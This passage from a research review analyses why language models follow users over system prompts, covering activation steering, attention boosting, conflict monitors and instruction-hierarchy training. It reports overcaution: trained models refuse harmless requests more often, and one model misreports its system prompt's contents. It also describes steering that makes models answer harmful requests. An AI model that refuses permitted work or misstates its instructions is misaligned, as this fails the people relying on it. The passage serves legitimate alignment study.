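At a strength of 5, the average of the four directions reached 39.5%, while the individual directions reached only 11% to 26%. This makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. The direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 15.6%.

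An invented example with two activations shows how this can happen. When the model follows the system prompt, the first activation is higher by 2 on average but varies a lot, with a variance of 4. The second is higher by only 0.2 but hardly varies, with a variance of 0.01. The best separator divides each difference by the variance (if the two activations vary independently):

2 / 4 = 0.5 and 0.2 / 0.01 = 20

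It therefore points almost entirely along the second activation, which is the more reliable clue. If only the first activation influences later layers, steering along this direction does almost nothing, because a strength of 7 changes the first activation by less than 0.2.

Conversely, steering can work even when decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that induced a task with over 90% accuracy even though translating them into words gave incoherent results.

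A vector that changes the response may do so through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, trained models to write down the state after each move in a series. They then edited a model's internal representation of the current state but left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, so it was computing from the edited state.

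In contrast, Shih and colleagues found that ordinary steering vectors had little effect on two language tasks when they were the size of the natural change in activations. The vectors had to be 26 and 77 times as large. It would be useful to compare the strength of Balp-Straffon and colleagues' vector with the natural difference in activations between following the system prompt and following the user.

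### Turning up the system prompt

Other researchers skip the search for a direction and amplify the instruction itself. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head and layer. If a head gave the instruction a share p of its attention, the new share is

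p′ = e^B · p / (e^B · p + 1 − p)

With p at 10% and e^B at 9, the share rises to 50%. On Llama-3-8B, the intervention raised success from 69% to 88% on tasks that ask for an emotional tone. It had little effect on factual questions or on avoiding toxic text. None of the 15 tasks tested system prompts against conflicting user instructions.

In one of their controls, steering along a random direction succeeded 82.5% of the time on tasks that try to make the model answer harmful requests, more often than any purpose-built method. So in any steering study, changing the model's behavior isn't enough to show what a vector represents.

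Zeng and colleagues' V-Steer applies a similar idea to system/user conflicts. It uses the logit attribution described earlier to find attention heads in which the user's instruction contributes more than the system prompt's to the first token of the response. In those heads, it multiplies the information stored for the system prompt's instruction by 3.5 and for the user's by 0.25. On the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, V-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's system compliance rate from 6.8% to 83.5%.

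The choice of heads mattered. Changing a random half of the heads gave 58.6%, and changing only the heads that V-Steer leaves unchanged gave 5.4%. On IHEval tasks without a conflict, the average score fell by just 2 points.

V-Steer makes its changes after the model has processed the whole prompt, so Llama-3.1-8B must still have had enough information to follow the system prompt in most of these conflicts. But the result fits both kinds of failure. Amplifying the system prompt would make its instruction harder to miss if the model had been overlooking it, and could also change which instruction the model follows if it had detected the conflict but favored the user.

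The researchers also marked the two conflicting instructions and chose which to amplify, rather than leaving either step to the model. When they amplified the lower-status side of social conflicts instead, Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher-status side only 14.9% of the time, down from 42.1%. An automatic version that located the instructions from attention patterns reached 34.2% on the system/user conflicts, far below the 83.5% reached when the researchers marked them.

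### Adding or removing a signal of conflict

All these interventions push toward one side. A test of detection, as noted earlier, needs a vector that compares conflict with no conflict:

v = average activations in conflicts − average activations in compatible prompts

The crossed design from the previous section suits this well because the subtraction cancels anything that depends on only one of the instructions. To find the attention heads that respond to conflict, *Diagnose, Localize, Align* (2025) already uses matched prompts that differ only in whether the instructions are compatible.

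Researchers could first remove the signal from conflicts in which the model obeys the system prompt. With v scaled to length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (h · v)v

Researchers should remove the conflict signal at every layer, because later layers can otherwise rebuild it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) did this with a direction linked to an unwanted type of response, and the number of such responses fell from 21 of 50 to 9. Removing a random direction reduced it only to 19. If removing the conflict signal lowered compliance but didn't change responses to prompts with compatible instructions, the model must have been using the signal. Gemma-4-31B would be a better subject than Llama-3.1-8B, which complies too rarely for its compliance to fall much.

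Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, ran a comparable experiment on the Stroop task, in which a model must name the color of a printed word and ignore what the word says. Hu switched off a group of internal features linked to conflict in InternVL 3.5 4B. When word and color disagreed, errors rose from 17.5% to 59.2% if the preceding word had matched its color, and from 2.5% to 20.8% if it hadn't. When word and color agreed, performance hardly changed. But the altered model sometimes just repeated the word "ink", so part of the rise may come from general damage to the model.

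The more direct test is to add the vector to the model's activations on conflicting prompts where it follows the user. If the model then followed the higher-priority instruction more often, that would point to a detection failure, as it would after a written warning. No change would mean little unless the vector makes the model recognize the conflict. Researchers could check this by asking the steered model whether its instructions conflict, as *Slot Machines* did with conflicting descriptions. They should also add the vector on prompts with compatible instructions, where it shouldn't change the length of the post.

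Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues came close to this with conflicts over facts. They took questions that Llama-3.3-70B had answered correctly despite a user's false claim, and amplified its representations of both rival answers while keeping its written reasoning fixed. The final answer changed to the false one in 10.3% of cases when the prompt contained a rule to trust the user, but in only 1.4% when the rule was to trust the model's own knowledge. Because the intervention was the same in both cases, they argue that the model used the increased conflict as a cue to apply the rule.

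But the earlier objection about nearly tied answers applies here too, because the rule to trust the user may already have narrowed the correct answer's lead. Researchers could control for this by comparing cases in which the correct answer starts with the same lead under both rules.

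## What warnings, monitoring and training reveal about the failing stage

Developers can rarely edit a model's activations, but they can reword a prompt, add a warning or train the model further. These repairs can also help show whether the model failed to detect a conflict or resolved it wrongly. If a repair acts on only one step and the failures disappear, that step was probably the one that failed. We learn little about any one step from a repair that acts on several at once.

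A warning that only points out an instruction conflict helps only a model that had missed the conflict. If the warning also says which instruction to follow, it can also help a model that noticed the conflict but would have resolved it wrongly. Most of the warnings that researchers have given language models are of this second kind.

### Stating the order of priority

The simplest repair is to state the instruction hierarchy in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues began IHEval's system prompts with a short guideline that gave the order of priority and told models to use it to resolve conflicts. LLaMA-3.1-70B's average score under conflict rose only from 14.0 to 17.1. GPT-4o's score fell from 71.7 to 65.7 on the language tasks and from 63.2 to 56.0 on tool use.

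The guideline's small effect is only weak evidence that the models were missing conflicts. The guideline supplies the ranking without pointing to any particular conflict, so it should have helped much more if the models had noticed the conflicts and just didn't know which instruction should win. But the guideline is part of the system prompt, so a model that overlooks the developer's rules, or gives them no special weight, may treat the guideline the same way.

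Stating a precedence rule is a cleaner test when the conflicting sources have no prior ranking, because the rule then supplies a ranking that was missing. In Pandey's experiment with stored user preferences and developer procedures, adding a line that gave the procedures absolute precedence raised compliance in the two stronger models. Those models still broke the rule in 3% to 10% of runs, and a missing rule can't explain these failures. In the smallest model, the added line lowered compliance on conflicts over facts and procedures.

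### Stating every rank as well

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* gives models the rank of each instruction along with the rule. The coding half of its benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 427 programming tasks, each with 12 style instructions on matters such as indentation and quotation marks. Each instruction is tagged with a priority number, and on average six of the 12 should win. To pass, the code must work and satisfy every winning instruction.

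This strict scoring makes models look worse at single conflicts than they are. If a model satisfied each of six winning instructions 92% of the time, independently, and its code always worked, it would pass

0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61

of the tasks, which is GPT-5.4's score with a high level of reasoning.

The coding tasks also come in versions with 6, 8 and 12 priority levels, all with the same number of winning instructions. The 6-level version had no conflicts. Between the 6-level and 12-level versions, scores fell by 6.8 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 24.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the other models in between. Tags gave every instruction's rank, so the models didn't have to work out who gave each instruction. But they had to find the conflicting instructions among a larger number and then compare their ranks, and the drop could come from either step.

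Another test comes closer to isolating the ranking step. In the standard format, the instruction with the lowest number wins. An alternative format uses larger numbers, such as 55 or 91, and the highest wins. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 8.4 points lower and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 8.0 points lower with the alternative format, although the same instructions conflicted and the same ones should have won. Some of these models' failures therefore probably come from comparing ranks wrongly. Changing the numbers by up to 3 without changing their order also reversed the pass or fail result on 16.4% of GPT-5.4's tasks, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs.

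Models have had little training on hierarchies with so many levels. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, no earlier published method trained models on a hierarchy of more than three or four levels.

### Emphasizing the system prompt

Geng and colleagues did not state the ranking but emphasized the developer's instruction by adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint". The table compares system compliance rates with and without this sentence, for short prompts and for longer versions of the same conflicts.

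| Model | Short, plain | Short, emphasized | Long, plain | Long, emphasized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 17.8% | 25.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 32.6% | 41.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.8% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 63.8% | 35.8% | 40.7% |

Emphasis helped in all but one comparison, and most with Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on short prompts. A longer system prompt doesn't have this effect by itself. When the system prompt repeated the user's task without added emphasis, compliance on short prompts fell in five of the six models, including GPT-4o, where it fell from 47.0% to 31.3%.

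The sentence makes the developer's instruction harder to overlook. It also states that the instruction is not a default the user can change, and it may give that instruction more weight against the user's. GPT-4o's 17-point gain could come from any of these effects, so it isn't evidence for a detection failure over a resolution failure.

### Warnings that name the winner

Kariyappa and Suh tested three repairs on IHEval-Long, in which up to eight turns of unrelated chat separate the conflicting instructions. For the simplest, they added a fixed warning as a system message after the user's conflicting message. In it, they told the model to follow any higher-priority instruction that conflicted with the latest user message, but still do the rest of the user's task. The warning sharply reduced failures on rules in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3.

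The warning doesn't repeat the developer's rule, so in most of the conflicts it fixed, the models must have been able to recover the rule from the conversation, even eight turns later. But the warning both prompts the model to check the latest message for a conflict and states which side wins. It also comes at the end of the conversation, where many models give instructions the most weight. Zhang and colleagues' guideline stated much the same priority rule at the start and had little effect, although they tested older models.

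The parallel input monitor gives a more specific warning. While the model begins its response, a second copy runs the input check described earlier, which detected nearly all the conflicts over rules. If the check finds a conflict, the software discards the response, adds a warning written by the second copy, and has the model start again. For the post about Japan, the warning might tell the model to keep to the system prompt's minimum length, ignore the request for a shorter post, and still write about Japan. The monitor reduced failures on rules more than the fixed warning did.

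Such a warning identifies both the conflict and the instruction that should win, so it can fix either a detection failure or a resolution failure. The two invented models from earlier both follow the user in 60% of conflicts, Model A mainly because it misses the conflicts and Model B mainly because it resolves them wrongly. We assume that either model obeys such a warning 95% of the time.

| Warning | Model A follows the user | Model B follows the user |
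|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| "Two of your instructions conflict." | 20% | 60% |
| "Two of your instructions conflict. Follow the system prompt." | 5% | 5% |

Telling the models which instruction takes priority cuts failures by about 92% in both, although they fail for different reasons. Only the warning that leaves out which instruction takes priority distinguishes the two models, and none of Kariyappa and Suh's repairs takes that form.

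### Checking the draft

In the third repair, the sequential output monitor, the model drafts a response and then reviews it for violations of higher-priority instructions. If it finds one, it receives the violated instruction and a suggested correction, and edits the draft. Of the three repairs, this one worked best on rules, reducing failures by 81% to 99% across the three models.

The output monitor's success shows that the models can usually recognize and correct a bad response. It doesn't show why they wrote one, because the monitor can repair a violation whatever caused it. The final edit is also easier than the original task, since the model only has to satisfy one instruction that someone has already picked out.

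Among the remaining failures with available reasoning traces, both monitors reduced the share of identification and resolution failures and increased the share of realization failures. We would expect this from the input monitor because its warning supplies both the conflict and the instruction that takes priority, leaving the model only to carry out the decision. The result helps separate realization failures from the other two types, but it doesn't separate identification failures from resolution failures.

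Results were more mixed for safety conflicts. The fixed warning sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse, and both monitors left many of its failures uncorrected, often because the monitor accepted a refusal that quoted the protected phrase. Under adversarial pressure, the input monitor had already warned the model about the conflict in most of the failures that remained, so a missed conflict is a poor explanation for them.

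The monitors had little effect on compliance in conversations without a conflict. For Gemma-4-31B, compliance in these conversations was 98.4% with no monitor, 97.9% with the input monitor and 98.3% with the output monitor. The input monitor increased the median response time by 17% and the output monitor by 48%.

### Training a model to answer as if the conflict weren't there

Wallace and colleagues (2024) needed training examples in which the response ignores the lower-ranking instruction. For single-purpose tasks such as translation, they generated these with a temporary system message that told a model to treat any instructions in the user's text as part of the text. They discarded responses that followed those instructions anyway, then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the rest without the temporary message.

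Training on the hierarchy examples improved robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of conflict deliberately left out of training. The baseline was a model that had the same training without those examples. Training also improved robustness much more than stating the hierarchy in a system message did. General abilities stayed about the same, but the trained model refused more often on two sets of harmless requests designed to resemble forbidden ones.

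The transfer to new kinds of conflict suggests that the model learned something general, but not necessarily how to notice conflicts. A model could ignore the user's instruction by detecting the conflict and dropping the user's side, or by giving less weight to anything in a user message that sounds like a command. The GPT-3.5 model from an earlier section refused to set aside its rules even when the system prompt instructed it to, which shows that a model can follow such a habit instead of the instruction hierarchy.

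### Rewarding only the final answer

In March 2026, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI published IH-Challenge, a dataset for reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries many responses and the successful ones become more likely. Each task has a higher-ranking instruction, such as to output valid JSON, and a program that checks whether the response satisfies it. Another model writes the conflicting lower-ranking message during training, so the conflicts stay challenging as the first model improves.

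The tasks are deliberately simple so that a failure reflects the instruction conflict rather than task difficulty. Grading by program avoids the errors of a model judge. The training also includes harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. Refusing these counts as a failure, to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

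GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The gains varied with the roles involved:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| System against user | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Harmless requests like those in training | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

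The reward can't tell us which step improved. In a simplified form, each update changes the model's weights in the direction

r · ∇ log π(reasoning, response | conversation)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the whole output, ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest, and r is the reward. The whole output receives a single reward, which depends only on whether the response passes. The update therefore reinforces whatever led to a pass, whether the model detected the conflict and ranked the instructions or passed by habit.

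The scores can't tell us either. Suppose a model complies only if it detects the conflict, resolves it correctly and carries out the decision, with probabilities of 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98:

0.88 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84

If training makes detection almost perfect, the result is

0.999 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.95

If we swap the starting probabilities, so that the model detects 97% of conflicts and resolves 88% of those correctly, perfecting resolution also takes it from 0.84 to 0.95.

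Robustness can improve without any better handling of conflicts, because a model that refuses more often will pass more tests that prohibit something. When Guo and colleagues left out the harmless requests that look forbidden, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957. But the score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

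The flat score for conflicts between system and developer is the best clue to what the model learned. If the model had become better at noticing incompatible instructions in general, that score should have risen too. The model may instead have become warier of user messages in particular, which would raise compliance without improving detection. However, the training may have included few conflicts between system and developer, or some test cases may be too debatable for any model to score much above 0.86.

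Guo and colleagues also tried repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the lower-ranking one. This made GPT-5-Mini more robust before training. After training, such add-ons brought at most small gains in robustness and larger losses in general ability, and some reduced robustness. Training may have already fixed the failures that a reminder fixes, in which the model loses track of the instruction. But the trained model already scored 94%, so any add-on had little room to improve it.

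### Training models to reason about the hierarchy

Zheng and colleagues trained reasoning models to consider, before answering, how the user's message relates to the system prompt. Their dataset, VerIH, has 7,192 examples with rules that a program can check. In half of the examples, a Claude model rewrote the user's message to conflict with the system prompt. The reward again depends on the final answer, but the hint described earlier stays in the system prompt during training and testing.

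They also used a Claude model to judge whether each reasoning trace discusses the relationship between the two messages. That lets us compare something close to noticing with compliance on IHEval's conflicts:

| Qwen3-8B | Traces that discuss the relationship | Score under conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 43.3% | 34.8 |
| With the hint | 68.1% | 46.5 |
| With the hint, after training | 91.5% | 63.5 |

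Training may have done little except make the model discuss the relationship more often. A rough estimate treats the scores as compliance rates, which they are only approximately, and assumes that the model never complies without discussing the relationship. When the model discusses the relationship, it would then comply 46.5 / 68.1 ≈ 68% of the time before training and 63.5 / 91.5 ≈ 69% after. On these assumptions, nearly all of the gain comes from more frequent discussion, and the model resolves conflicts about as well as before.

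The conclusion depends on the second assumption. If the model complies in a fifth of the cases where it doesn't discuss the relationship between the messages, its compliance rate when it does is 59% before training and 68% after, which would mean resolution improved too. Separate scores for traces with and without the discussion would settle this. The trained model also discussed the relationship in 77.9% of cases where the messages were compatible, so discussing it is not the same as detecting a conflict.

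Another comparison measures how much of the gain depends on seeing conflicts in training. Zheng and colleagues trained the same models on an equal number of examples without any:

| Model | Hint only | Trained without conflicts | Trained with conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.3 | 42.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 54.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.8 | 53.0 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 20.0 | 22.1 | 38.3 |

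Training on examples without conflicts produced 12% to 44% of the full gain. This share can't come from practice at ranking incompatible instructions, and more likely reflects better attention to the developer's rules in general. The rest requires examples with conflicts, but these give practice at both noticing conflicts and ranking instructions, so the remaining gain can't be attributed to either skill alone.

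A model can score high under conflict without written reasoning. Qwen3-14B scored 62.1 when Zheng and colleagues trained and tested it without reasoning, and 66.0 with reasoning. But in a safety test, the version with reasoning properly answered 96.4% of harmless requests, while the version without it properly answered only 12.8%. The version without reasoning had apparently learned to be restrictive rather than to recognize when instructions conflict.

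The gains also depended on the setting. Although VerIH contains only single-turn conflicts, training on it raised Qwen3-8B's score on conflicts in longer conversations from 40.6 to 84.5. On conflicts involving tool outputs, a role missing from the training data, the score rose only from 33.3 to 38.7. As with GPT-5-Mini, training seems to have improved how the model handles particular roles more than its general ability to notice conflicts, though the tool tasks may be harder for other reasons.

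After training, Qwen3-8B can still fail by breaking its own correct decision or by missing an instruction, and in some cases its trace shows which happened. In one case, the system prompt allows fewer than four words in capitals and requires at least ten sentences, while the user wants at least five words in capitals and no more than five sentences. In its trace, the model identifies the conflict over capitals, gives priority to the system prompt and decides on at most three words in capitals. It then writes a ten-sentence advertisement in which every sentence starts with a verb in capitals. In another case, the model states in its trace that the system prompt doesn't mention passwords, although it does.

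### When a model reads better and complies less

*Seeing Through Conflicts* (Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar, 2026) extended VerIH to models that process images. It turned the user's message into an image of text and left the conflict unchanged. Training on text alone carried over only partly to instructions in images.

One of their safety tests measures two steps separately. The model must first decipher a harmful request in an image, and the system prompt forbids it to comply. A judge model recorded whether Qwen3-VL-8B had recovered the request, and Sansoterra and colleagues calculated the rate of harmful compliance only for the requests it had. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all requests with which the model complied:

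| Version | Failed to recover the request | Complied, of requests recovered | Complied, of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 22.8% | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained on text | 3.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% |
| Trained on text and images | 4.8% | 15.3% | 14.6% |

After training on the hierarchy, the model recovered far more of the requests and complied with about twice as many. Some of the untrained model's apparent obedience came from failing to identify what the user wanted, so a benchmark that scored only final answers would make the trained model look worse at following the hierarchy.

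That doesn't account for all of the increase, because the model also complied more often with the requests it recovered. Those requests may include harder ones that the untrained model couldn't read. On a test with requests that are easier to decipher, training on text lowered harmful compliance from 11.4% to 5.4%.
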